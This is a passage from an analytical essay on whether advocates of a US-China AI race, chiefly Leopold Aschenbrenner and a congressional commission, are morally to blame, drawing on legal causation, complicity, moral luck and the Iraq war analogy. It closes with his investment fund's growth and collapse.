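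Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting, and the dispute over them remains unresolved, according to Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

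These talks are good evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that race framing makes cooperation impossible. They are weaker evidence that the framing does no harm, since the two governments might have agreed on more, and sooner, without it. Rhetoric can also be a poor predictor of policy. Within about a week after Bessent publicly rebuked Senator Sanders over cooperation on AI, Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on the subject, with Bessent leading the American side.

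## If officials made the decisions, can the advocates still be blamed?

Advocates can argue that responsibility stops with those who had the power to refuse. The Commission couldn't fund an AGI programme, and Aschenbrenner couldn't stop chips from reaching China. Presidents, members of Congress and company boards made the decisions, and other people were advising them to do the opposite. In legal terms, these decision-makers were intervening agents, people whose free choice comes between one person's act and the harm that follows.

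### A free choice as a fresh start

The objection comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Their rule, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes, is that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. It applies when the second person means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. In 2007 the House of Lords relied on this rule to clear a man named Kennedy of manslaughter. He had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the other man was an adult who knew what he was taking.

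Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, uses psychological experiments to argue that ordinary people, as well as lawyers, treat choices as special when they identify causes. Honoré defends the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* with the example of a student who passes an exam. Without some such limit, the success would belong equally to the student's parents, teacher and doctor, and to whoever paid the grant.

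But Honoré also says that the law often holds people responsible for advising, encouraging or misinforming others. If someone deceives another person into acting, we would naturally say the deceiver caused the act. Advice has a weaker influence, but a person can still be responsible for giving it, even if nobody can show that it changed the decision. English criminal law has separate rules for people who aid, abet, counsel or procure a crime, and these apply even when the criminal acted freely.

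The rule also requires the later choice to be informed. Suppose a member of Congress supported a race because a commissioner had said that China was in one. If the commissioner was wrong, the member relied partly on bad information, though the member could have asked the intelligence agencies.

Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, explains that Hart and Honoré count an act as less voluntary when it was the person's only real choice in a difficult situation. Advocates who told officials that America had no choice but to race therefore can't easily say that the officials chose freely. They could reply that China had removed the other options, but this works only if they were right about China.

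### Blame doesn't run out

The objection also seems to depend on there being a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Michael Zimmerman, who took the strict view of ignorance described earlier, thought this was a mistake. He compared it to sharing out a pie, where more people means smaller slices. If a woman hires a killer, his guilt doesn't reduce hers. Likewise, a president can be fully responsible for a reckless policy while the adviser who urged it is also responsible.

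An intervening act can still reduce a person's responsibility. If a bomber's fuse goes out and a passing enemy of the victim relights it, the bomber seems less responsible for the death, but the same would be true if lightning had relit it. The bomber's responsibility depends on how much the bomber contributed, not on whether someone else is to blame. To reduce their own share, advocates therefore have to show that their advice had little effect, which a president's guilt doesn't establish.

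Compensation works differently from blame. If a victim loses $1 million, the people responsible normally owe $1 million between them, so the more one of them pays, the less the others owe.

### When the official's choice was the aim

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different test from Hart and Honoré's. He thought that the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it breaks the connection with whatever prompted it, even if the reaction is voluntary. He also compared influencing someone to pulling a trigger. If very slight pressure is enough to make the person act, the act is mostly their own, but if it takes very strong pressure, the act belongs partly to whoever applied it.

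David Sacks's call to Trump on the morning of the postponed AI order shows how these ideas can conflict. Trump already disliked regulation, so he probably didn't need much persuading, and the decision was largely his own. But *Novus Actus and Beyond* adds that people who consciously exploit someone's inclinations aren't excused because that person was easy to persuade. If Sacks talked about China because he knew it would persuade Trump, Trump's readiness to agree doesn't excuse him.

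Lawyers also have a saying that intended consequences are never too remote. Courts usually ask whether a result was foreseeable because it would be unfair to blame people who had no reason to hold back. Someone trying to cause a result they shouldn't cause already has a reason to hold back. The Commission asked Congress to fund a race, so it could foresee that Congress might do so.

This reply has two limits. First, it supports blame only if racing was wrong, since there is nothing wrong with aiming at a good policy. Second, it covers only what the advocates intended, which was to influence the US government. None of them wanted China to start a crash programme or a company to lose control of its AI, so what they could have foreseen still matters in judging their blame for those results.

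Beijing's reaction was fairly easy to foresee. In a 1971 English case, a woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's advances, and the court held him responsible for her injuries because her reaction was not so "daft" that nobody could have expected it. A government that loses its supply of advanced chips can also be expected to start making its own. The comparison applies most directly to the officials who imposed the controls, but anyone who recommended them could also have foreseen the reaction.

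### Degrees of complicity

A person is complicit when they take part in someone else's wrong. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that a person can be complicit without making any difference to what happens. For example, someone who volunteers as a lookout during a burglary is complicit even if the burglars don't know he is there and the police never come.

Kutz's main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memos on interrogation after the September 11 attacks. They said they had only supplied neutral information about the law. Kutz thinks the memos were so one-sided that they amounted to encouragement, and that the lawyers were complicit in torture even if it would have happened without their advice. He thinks it is enough that the advice could have made a difference.

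Gardner (2007) disagrees in *Complicity and Causality*. He thinks accomplices always make a difference, but do so through the people they help or encourage. On this view, an essay that influenced nobody can't make its author complicit in a race, though the author may still have been careless.

Unlike Kutz's lookout, most race advocates thought they were recommending the right thing. Criminal law usually requires an accomplice to intend to help with the crime, or at least to know about it. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) imagines a bedridden employee who needs papers from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a man he knows is a burglar. The burglar later comes back and empties the safe. The employee was reckless, but he didn't intend to help with a burglary, so the law wouldn't normally treat him as an accomplice.

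Kadish examines three reasons why the criminal law might not treat reckless helpers as accomplices. Reckless people may be less culpable than the criminals they help, ordinary life would be difficult if everyone had to worry about how others might misuse their help, and people tend to think that each person is responsible only for their own acts. He concludes that only the last reason really rules out reckless complicity, and he doubts that it deserves so much weight. He still doesn't want to extend the criminal law, but people can criticise a careless adviser without treating the advice as a crime. A negligent call for a race can therefore deserve some blame, though less than knowingly urging others to do wrong.

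In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for their own act, how much that act contributes to the wrong, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A shared purpose increases the blame, but a helper can be to blame without one.

One part of contribution is what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the share of possible routes to the wrong, weighted by probability, on which the helper's act is essential. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that America will start a crash programme for AGI, made up of a 10% chance that it will do so because of the Commission's recommendation and a 30% chance that it will do so by routes that don't need the recommendation. The recommendation's centrality is then 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

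### Advising Congress and writing for whoever reads

The defence that officials made the final choice is particularly weak for the Commission, because Congress created it to influence such choices. The Commission delivered its report directly to the people who could act on it and suggested how to carry out the proposal, including what priority rating to give equipment. Members of Congress could also reasonably assume that a body with a professional staff and classified briefings had checked its claims, which makes it harder for the Commission to blame them for relying on its advice.

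By contrast, a senator's aide might happen to read an essay on a train. The aide would have no special reason to trust it, and the essayist would have had no reason to expect the senator to hear about it. Aschenbrenner's case falls somewhere in between. He wrote about what the American government should do and hoped Americans would read him, but he couldn't count on Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, sharing his essay online.

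The Commission had a stronger duty to be careful, but Congress never created the programme it asked for. On Gardner's view, the Commission therefore has little to be complicit in. Kutz is stricter, and defends a rule found in some American states under which trying to help with a crime can be enough for complicity, even if the crime never takes place.

### The experts on Iraq's weapons

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They found no stockpiles. Critics mainly blamed President Bush and his officials, but they also blamed experts and journalists who had no power to send troops.

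Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had worked for President Clinton, was one of the most influential of these experts. In 2002 he published "The Threatening Storm: The Case for Invading Iraq". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The War Expert*, he argued that Saddam was seeking a nuclear weapon and that only a full-scale invasion could stop the threat. His background helped win over commentators who distrusted Bush. Washington Monthly's *Mistakes, Excuses and Painful Lessons From the Iraq War* (2013) quotes Bill Keller of the New York Times calling the book "surely the most influential book of this season".

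In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* (2004), Pollack tried to explain how he and others had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. He admitted that the case for war was "considerably weaker than I believed beforehand" (quoted in The Arabist, *Iraq WMD evidence reconsidered*). He had relied on a consensus among intelligence agencies, outside experts and former UN inspectors. That is a substantial excuse, and a better one than Helberg's, since there was no such public consensus in 2024 that the Chinese state was racing to AGI.

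Some of the criticism concerned the war's cost, not the weapons. The American Prospect's *Easy Cheap War* quotes Pollack's claim that it was "unimaginable" that America would have to contribute hundreds of billions of dollars, which it did. He had underestimated the downsides of his own advice, as Kuiken later did when he passed quickly over the risks of a race.

Others defended themselves by pointing to their sources. The New York Times reporter Judith Miller said she was only as good as her sources, according to Common Dreams' *Double Fail* (2013). openDemocracy quotes Pollack as saying that he had been "parroting the claims of so-called experts" on one point. This is a weak defence for someone readers trusted as an expert. The columnist Matt Miller was more candid in *My Iraq mistake* (2010). He pointed out that he was "a pundit, not a president", but still wrote that he "blew it" by not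 being sceptical enough.

Fullilove, in *Hawks must admit they got Iraq wrong*, notes that Bush called the 2004 election his "accountability moment" and that pundits never had one. Officials have more power, but voters can remove them, whereas public criticism may be the only thing a columnist has to fear. The objection is therefore partly a reason to criticize advocates. Such criticism can also go too far. The Week's *The crusade against Iraq War supporters has forgotten someone* complains that critics wrote to the commentator David Frum as if he were personally responsible for thousands of deaths. The "someone" in the headline was Hillary Clinton, who had voted for the war as a senator.

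Advocates of the Iraq war supported one identifiable decision, and it led to deaths that people could count. The AI race has involved many smaller decisions, and the worst harms that critics fear haven't happened. These differences make the charge against AI advocates weaker for now. But the claims about Iraq were easier to expose, because saying that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction couldn't make it true. A false claim that China is racing could become true by prompting China to race, and the person who made it might then never have to admit a mistake.

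### Do mentors and funders share the blame?

If an advocate can be responsible for what officials do, perhaps the people who taught and paid the advocate are too. Members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into AI safety, argued about this online when the Commission published its report in November 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked for a philanthropic fund linked to the movement before he joined OpenAI.

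One member, who had spent the day crying over the report, wrote that the movement had contributed to it through carelessness and self-importance. Another asked whether the movement had made Aschenbrenner write as he did. A member answered that he probably wouldn't have written his essay without the movement's ideas and mentors. Someone replied that nobody would have built nuclear weapons without the physicists of the 1930s either, and that Aschenbrenner's mentors had hardly been hoping for an arms race.

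The reply is right about mentors in general. Honoré's student would not have passed without a teacher, but this doesn't make the teacher responsible for everything the student later does with that knowledge. Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) argues that an accomplice must have done something that contributed to the wrong, so belonging to the same movement is not enough. Lawson (2013) would blame people who knowingly take part in a collective harm even if they don't intend the harm. That could include a funder who read a draft calling for a race and paid to promote it, but not one who had supported the author's earlier work on something else.

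Another participant made the more general charge that, after years of telling people superintelligence was coming soon and would be immensely powerful, the movement should have expected some of them to try to build it first. A member asked in reply whether the movement should have lied. That is a good defense of stating the facts, because people need to hear true warnings. But someone giving a warning can still choose whom to tell first and whether to say plainly that racing would make the danger worse.

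The most serious charge was about export controls, which some members of the movement had promoted and celebrated as a success. One participant called the controls a declaration of hostility and thought that anyone who supported them must find an arms race acceptable. That goes too far, since a person might support the controls in the hope of slowing a race. But the members who promoted the controls were advocates themselves, so they have to defend their own advice, regardless of Aschenbrenner's essay. Others had opposed the controls from the start, so it makes little sense to blame the movement as a whole.

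### When an official's decision does weaken the blame

An adviser is less to blame when officials distort the advice. In a passage quoted in History News Network's *Kenneth Pollack Takes Another Look* (2004), Pollack accused Bush's officials of "creative omission" in presenting the intelligence on Iraq. Aschenbrenner could say that the White House used his talk of winning for a different purpose, to sell American technology around the world. This defence is weaker for the Commission, because it explicitly asked for a race.

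Blame also weakens when officials follow the advice but reject its safeguards. Before the Iraq war, Pollack warned that rebuilding the country would probably be the hardest and most important part. Aschenbrenner wanted allies to take part and the leader to spend its lead on safety, so he would be less responsible for a project that did neither. But this defence is weaker if officials were unlikely to accept the conditions. Recommending safeguards does little to excuse an adviser who could tell that officials would pursue the race without them. The Commission attached no safeguards to its AGI proposal.

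Finally, officials and companies may use the advice in a way nobody could have foreseen. When Schmidt and Work recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, they could hardly have guessed that people would later cite the same race as a reason to sell China advanced chips. They could much more easily have predicted that people would cite the race as a reason to oppose safety rules, since Zuckerberg had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2018.

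## If the race would have happened anyway, how much blame can one essay carry?

Even if officials' free choices don't clear him of blame, Aschenbrenner can say that the race would have happened without him. Other Americans had been warning about China's AI ambitions since 2017, and Washington restricted China's supply of chips two years before he published. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also competing with each other for customers and researchers, and would have carried on even if nobody had mentioned China. It is hard to say what would be different today if he had not published his essay in June 2024.

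The trouble with this defence is that nearly every advocate can use it. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo describes the consequence: if nobody's act makes a difference, nobody seems to have a reason to hold back, so presumably everyone goes ahead and the bad outcome follows.

The defence also conflates the claim that other people were urging the same thing with the claim that commercial rivalry would have produced the race even if nobody had urged it. The second claim would clear the advocates of much more blame than the first.

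### The firing squad

If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him, his death is overdetermined. It had more causes than it needed, so he would have died even if one of the soldiers had not fired.

The usual test of whether an act caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. When ten soldiers shoot a prisoner, he would still have died if any one of them had not fired. By this test, none of the soldiers caused his death, even though all ten shot him.

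Courts have faced real cases like this. In a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners had let sewage into a creek, and the stench ruined the property of a man downstream. No mill released enough to do the damage alone, and the creek would presumably have smelled just as bad with only 25 mills. The court still held all 26 owners responsible.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a case that is only superficially similar. Claire puts a lethal dose of poison in Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect.

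If several texts together persuaded officials to race, Aschenbrenner's essay helped cause the race, like one of the ten bullets. If commercial rivalry had already made the race certain, the essay is like the poison and didn't cause it. So an advocate who wants to avoid all blame has to show that the essay played no part in causing the race, which is harder than showing that other people wrote similar things.

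### Eight texts, any three of which would do

Suppose that eight influential texts endorse racing, officials read all of them before deciding, and any three would have been enough to persuade them. This example shows how much one text's measured contribution depends on the method used.

The "but for" test gives each text zero, because seven others remain without it.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative, the NESS test, from an idea of Hart and Honoré's. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Aschenbrenner's essay and any two of the other texts are together enough to persuade officials, but those two are not enough without the essay, so the essay was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was each of the others.

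This answer is much more sensible, but the NESS test doesn't measure how much each text contributed. Halpern also objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Poisoned tea is sufficient for death only if the drinker isn't immune, nobody gives her an antidote, and other conditions hold. Similarly, three texts might be sufficient to persuade officials who already fear China and have just seen an impressive chatbot, but not officials who haven't seen one.

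Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one supporter's vote was decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In the example of the eight texts, five of the others would have to disappear, leaving the essay and two more, before the essay was decisive, so its degree of responsibility is also 1/6.

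The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives another answer. If the eight texts appear one at a time in random order, and all the credit goes to whichever completes the set of three, each text's share is its chance of coming third, which is 1/8.

| Measure | What it asks | Any three texts are enough | All eight texts are needed |
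|---|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | Would the race have failed to happen without this text? | No (0) | Yes (1) |
| NESS test | Was it a necessary part of some sufficient set? | Yes | Yes |
| Chockler and Halpern | How close was it to being decisive? | 1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley value | What is its fair share of the joint result? | 1/8 | 1/8 |

None of these numbers measures blame. Chockler and Halpern admit that their formula ignores people's intentions and the alternatives they had, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. It gives a score of 1 to both the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election, though the second could reasonably feel less responsible. The scores are also not shares of a total, since eight texts at 1/6 each add up to 4/3. Halpern later called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and noted that 1/2ᵏ sometimes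 fits people's intuitions better. Using it would cut the essay's score from 1/6 to 1/32 on the same facts.

Shapley shares do add up to 1, but they wrongly let advocates reduce their guilt by recruiting more advocates. If a lobbying firm paid for eight more texts just like the first eight, each original author's share would fall from 1/8 to 1/16.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, raises a similar objection to equal shares, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Five people together save 25 lives, though four of them could have done it. If they share the credit equally, each is credited with saving five. The fifth person could then claim to have done better by joining in than by saving one stranger who would otherwise die, even though the other four would have saved all 25 anyway. A person's share of a joint result therefore doesn't measure the difference that person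 made.

Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which comes closer to the moral question. It is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their version of the firing squad, only one of ten rifles has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet is fully responsible for the death and the other nine aren't responsible at all, but all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

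Suppose an essayist thinks there is a 50% chance that commercial rivalry has already made the race certain, and a 50% chance that the eight-text example is accurate. The expected degree of responsibility is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/6, or 1/12. This figure reflects the essayist's beliefs, but not whether there was a good reason to publish.

### A small chance of doing great harm

Kagan answers the "no difference" defence by looking at the expected effect of a person's act. His example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't respond to each sale, but orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, that comes to one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

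For an essay, the chance may be much smaller and the harm much larger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing has a one in 10,000 chance of leading America into an all-out race it would otherwise have avoided, and that such a race adds one percentage point to the risk of a war that kills 100 million people. Publishing would then cause an expected 100 deaths (1/10,000 × 1/100 × 100 million), so an author can't dismiss the risk just because the essay will probably change nothing.

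Advocates can reply that the essay also has a small chance of preventing a permanent dictatorship, so its expected benefits may exceed its expected harms. This reply is fair, but it gives up the defence that the essay made no difference and returns to whether racing was good advice. Most advocates should be uncomfortable with that defence anyway, because they published to change policy. Aschenbrenner's answer to Patel about alerting China shows that he thought his essay might have some effect.

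The probability is the weak point in the calculation. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan's approach. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of his points is that details of a supply chain, such as its buffers, could make one purchase much less likely to trigger anything than the average suggests. For example, if a butcher always throws away a dozen unsold chickens, one more sale may just mean he throws away one fewer.

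Governments can also have a buffer against the effect of one more essay. A president who has heard for years that America must beat China may be so convinced that another essay has almost no chance of mattering. But an undecided president might be easy to sway, as the postponement of the AI order in May 2026 suggests. An author who doesn't know whether the president is undecided shouldn't make the convenient assumption that the essay won't matter.

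Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that some acts have no chance at all of making a difference. She thinks people can still have a reason to do or avoid them, because an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Her example is Americans voting for Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump. Many see their vote as real progress towards putting Clinton in the White House, without imagining that she will win by one vote.

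In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference", Nefsky argues that some contributions don't help because they are superfluous. Roughly, an act can help to bring about an outcome only if, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to happen because too few people act that way. By this test, an essay calling for a race could have helped to cause one if, in June 2024, it was still possible that America wouldn't race because too few people were urging it to. That seems likely for a crash programme to build superintelligence, which America still hadn't started more than two years later. It is much less likely for the contest over chips, which was already well under way.

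The title of Fanciullo's reply to Nefsky sums up the obvious worry that, if the world will be the same either way, it isn't clear why it should matter that someone helped. Nefsky's account is better at explaining why a contributor is involved in the result than at showing how bad the contribution was.

Nefsky also thinks the duties in these cases are usually "imperfect", meaning that people must do their part often enough, but not at every opportunity. Someone may take a Sunday drive, for example, but it would be wrong never to cut back on driving. This reasoning fits a columnist who mentions the race with China every week better than Aschenbrenner, whose one long essay was more like a campaign than a single drive. He was also one of perhaps a few dozen prominent advocates, so he would find it harder than one of millions of drivers to argue that his chance of making a difference was negligible.

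### How far the essay reached

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay spread beyond the specialist forums where most long essays on AI strategy get a few days of argument. Fortune (2025) reports that company founders and investors shared it with urgency, and that policymakers and national security officials also circulated it. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told the magazine he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide to act.

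*Panda vs. Eagle*, a critical article from around September 2024, also says the essay took the AI policy world by storm. Its writer wanted America to cooperate with China and had no reason to flatter Aschenbrenner, though critics sometimes exaggerate their opponents' influence.

One expert on AI governance told Fortune that the essay's ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs, and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. This partly supports the "no difference" defence, since officials might have heard the same ideas from company heads. But officials don't work in those labs, and Aschenbrenner gave them a version they would read. A former OpenAI researcher thought his timing was perfect even if some of his details were wrong.

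There is much less evidence that the essay changed anyone's decisions. Fortune relied mostly on Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and investors, and named no official who did anything differently because of the essay. The Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme five months after the essay appeared, which may reflect its influence, but the idea was older than the essay.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essay against events up to May 2026. Most of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure were holding up, but most of its political prescriptions hadn't been carried out or had been reversed. For example, the labs hadn't merged, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this could still change.

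The essay therefore had unusual reach but little visible uptake. Someone who thinks it deserves extra weight could count it as two ordinary texts in the earlier example. Its Shapley share then doubles to 1/4, because it completes the set if it comes second or third. The weighted version of Chockler and Halpern's formula gives it 2/7. But nobody has measured the essay's influence well enough to justify counting it as two texts rather than one or five.

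### Making a race worse

An advocate who brings a race forward is responsible for making it happen sooner, even if it would have happened anyway. Similarly, a murderer can't plead that the victim would have died eventually. If one text makes companies and governments move a week sooner, fifty such texts leave safety researchers with nearly a year less to do their work.

Advocates can also make a race more intense. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but all of them together cause terrible pain. Hostility between countries may build up in the same way, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more hostility makes a race more dangerous. These effects are plausible, but the effect of a single text is too small for anyone to detect.

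The essay's most distinctive effect may have been to make a national project to build superintelligence a respectable idea. A senator's aide who proposed one in 2021 would probably have sounded eccentric. By late 2024 the aide could point to a detailed argument by someone who had worked at OpenAI, and then to an official commission. Aaronson, who worries about this kind of effect, told Fortune that people who want to speed up AI at all costs will use the essay even if Aschenbrenner doesn't agree with them.

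When Aschenbrenner published his essay, few other prominent texts called for a race to superintelligence, so few could have taken its place. Schmidt and Work, for example, had called for a broad contest over technology, not a race to AGI. The defence that everyone was saying the same thing is therefore at its weakest here.

But Washington was also slowest to adopt this part of his message. Trump's officials mostly wanted to sell American technology abroad. By the time Trump and Xi were discussing "super intelligence" in September 2026, AI had advanced so much that they hardly needed an essay to see that it was important.

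### Blame whatever the effect

Many philosophers would say that even if the essay changed nothing, that doesn't settle how much its author is to blame. Adam Smith thought that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention behind an act. Immanuel Kant wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel, and by the same reasoning a bad or careless will is presumably no less bad when it has no effect.

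The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two would-be murderers, one who kills his victim and one who misses because his victim trips just as the bullet arrives. Most people blame the successful murderer more, and American law usually punishes him more. Yet most people also accept that nobody should be judged for things outside their control, and neither man controlled whether his victim tripped. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in the 1970s as the problem of moral luck.

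Aschenbrenner didn't control whether Ivanka Trump shared his essay. Another writer could have published the same argument in the same week, with the same evidence and hopes, and got forty readers. If luck doesn't affect blame, the two would be equally blameworthy, even if Aschenbrenner helped cause a race and the other writer didn't.

Khoury's *Moral Luck* explains how Michael Zimmerman tries to make this easier to accept by distinguishing how much blame people deserve (its degree) from how many things they are to blame for (its scope). A successful murderer is to blame for a death and one whose attempt fails isn't, but they deserve the same amount of blame. On this view, overdetermination could at most reduce the number of things Aschenbrenner is to blame for. It couldn't reduce how much blame he deserves for publishing the essay, if he deserves any.

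Once luck counts as an excuse, it is hard to limit which kinds of luck count. Nagel's example is a German who became a Nazi collaborator but might have led a blameless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Similarly, a writer with Aschenbrenner's opinions in 2010 would have had no impressive AI models to write about and few officials willing to listen. Zimmerman accepts that luck in people's circumstances counts too, and judges them by what they would freely have done in other circumstances. Khoury notes that this makes nearly everyone maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy, because a person would have done almost anything in some situation or other.

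Robert Hartman takes the opposite view, arguing that if luck in our circumstances can affect blame, luck in our results can too. If he is right, an author whose essay helped start a race deserves more blame than the one with forty readers, and the evidence about reach and uptake matters again.

Many philosophers prefer a middle position, in which luck in results doesn't affect blame but at least some other kinds of luck do. One version judges people for what they chose to do in the situation they were actually in, which seems the fairest way to judge an essay. Aschenbrenner has to answer for what he published in June 2024, given what he knew and why he did it, but he doesn't deserve extra blame because a famous person liked it.

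Not all of Aschenbrenner's reach was luck, though. He wrote for people with power and promoted the essay in a podcast interview that lasted more than four hours. Someone who tries to reach a government takes a bigger risk than someone who writes for friends, and takes it before anyone has shared the work. If Aschenbrenner deserves more blame than someone who wrote the same essay but went unread, it is because he knowingly took a bigger risk, and this would be true even if his essay had flopped.

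Judging the act includes judging its motives, and some of his count in his favour. He wanted a lead that would leave time for safety, and he eventually wanted a deal with China. Someone who made the same arguments without caring whether they were true would deserve much more blame, even if the effect were the same.

Good motives don't excuse carelessness, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two normally conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Neither driver meant harm, and if results don't affect blame, both are equally at fault for forgetting. The Commission is like the driver who met nobody, because it recommended a race without seriously weighing the dangers, but Congress never created the programme.

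## Do financial interests make the advocates more blameworthy?

Aschenbrenner wanted a long American lead partly so that researchers would have time to make AI safe. He also stood to make a lot of money if other people came to share his view of AI. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on 4 June 2024, the day he published his essay, Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm that would bet on AGI. An interest like this doesn't prove bad faith, although some critics treat it as proof. But people who may profit from a claim need to take more care over it than people who won't.

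### Aschenbrenner's fund

He had begun raising money before the essay appeared. By the time he spoke to Patel, four well-known technology investors were already backing the firm: Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. OpenAI had fired him that April. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some former colleagues wondered whether he had laid the groundwork for the firm while he still worked there, but that is speculation.

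Aschenbrenner was open about his firm, though not everywhere. On the "About" page of the essay's website, he wrote that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and he named the four investors. The page is undated, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) used the same words to introduce him at an event that September. In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) mentioned that he used to work at OpenAI but not that he was starting a fund.

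Journalists soon pointed out Aschenbrenner's financial interest in AI. On 23 June, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned readers that he was an AI investor and "not a disinterested party". In August, Kannegieter wrote that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for a fund based on the essay's thesis, and that financial incentives to hype AI called for intense scrutiny.

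Situational Awareness Partners (2025) reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it made its first sale to investors on 1 November 2024, five months after the essay appeared. By 29 December 2025, it had raised about $1.03 billion from 66 investors, with a minimum investment of $5 million. The fund's managers receive a management fee and a share of the profits. Aschenbrenner therefore gains when the fund's investments do well and when more people invest in it.

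| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $255 million | Holdings listed in its quarterly SEC filing |
| December 2025 | $1.03 billion | Money raised from investors |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | Holdings listed in its quarterly SEC filing |
| July 2026 | $45 billion | Reported peak in assets |
| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion | Reported assets after the collapse |

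The quarterly figures from Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* are only a rough guide to the fund's size, because quarterly filings leave out foreign shares, private companies and bets that a price will fall.

The fund's peak size is also uncertain. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gives the figure in the table, while *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that the fund had amassed "well over $20 billion". Borrowing may explain the gap, because a fund's total holdings include assets bought with borrowed money.

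This fund had reportedly borrowed a great deal, and when AI stocks fell in July 2026, its lenders demanded cash. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reports that on 24 July, Aschenbrenner told investors the fall was a buying opportunity and a good time to add money. Within a week he had sold about $16 billion of shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* reports that the fund lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. In his apology letter, Aschenbrenner partly blamed investors who had bet against his holdings and compared the episode to a bank run, which was also Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

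By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with banks and investors. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he was considering borrowing again and raising new money in 2027, though neither plan was final. The fund still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

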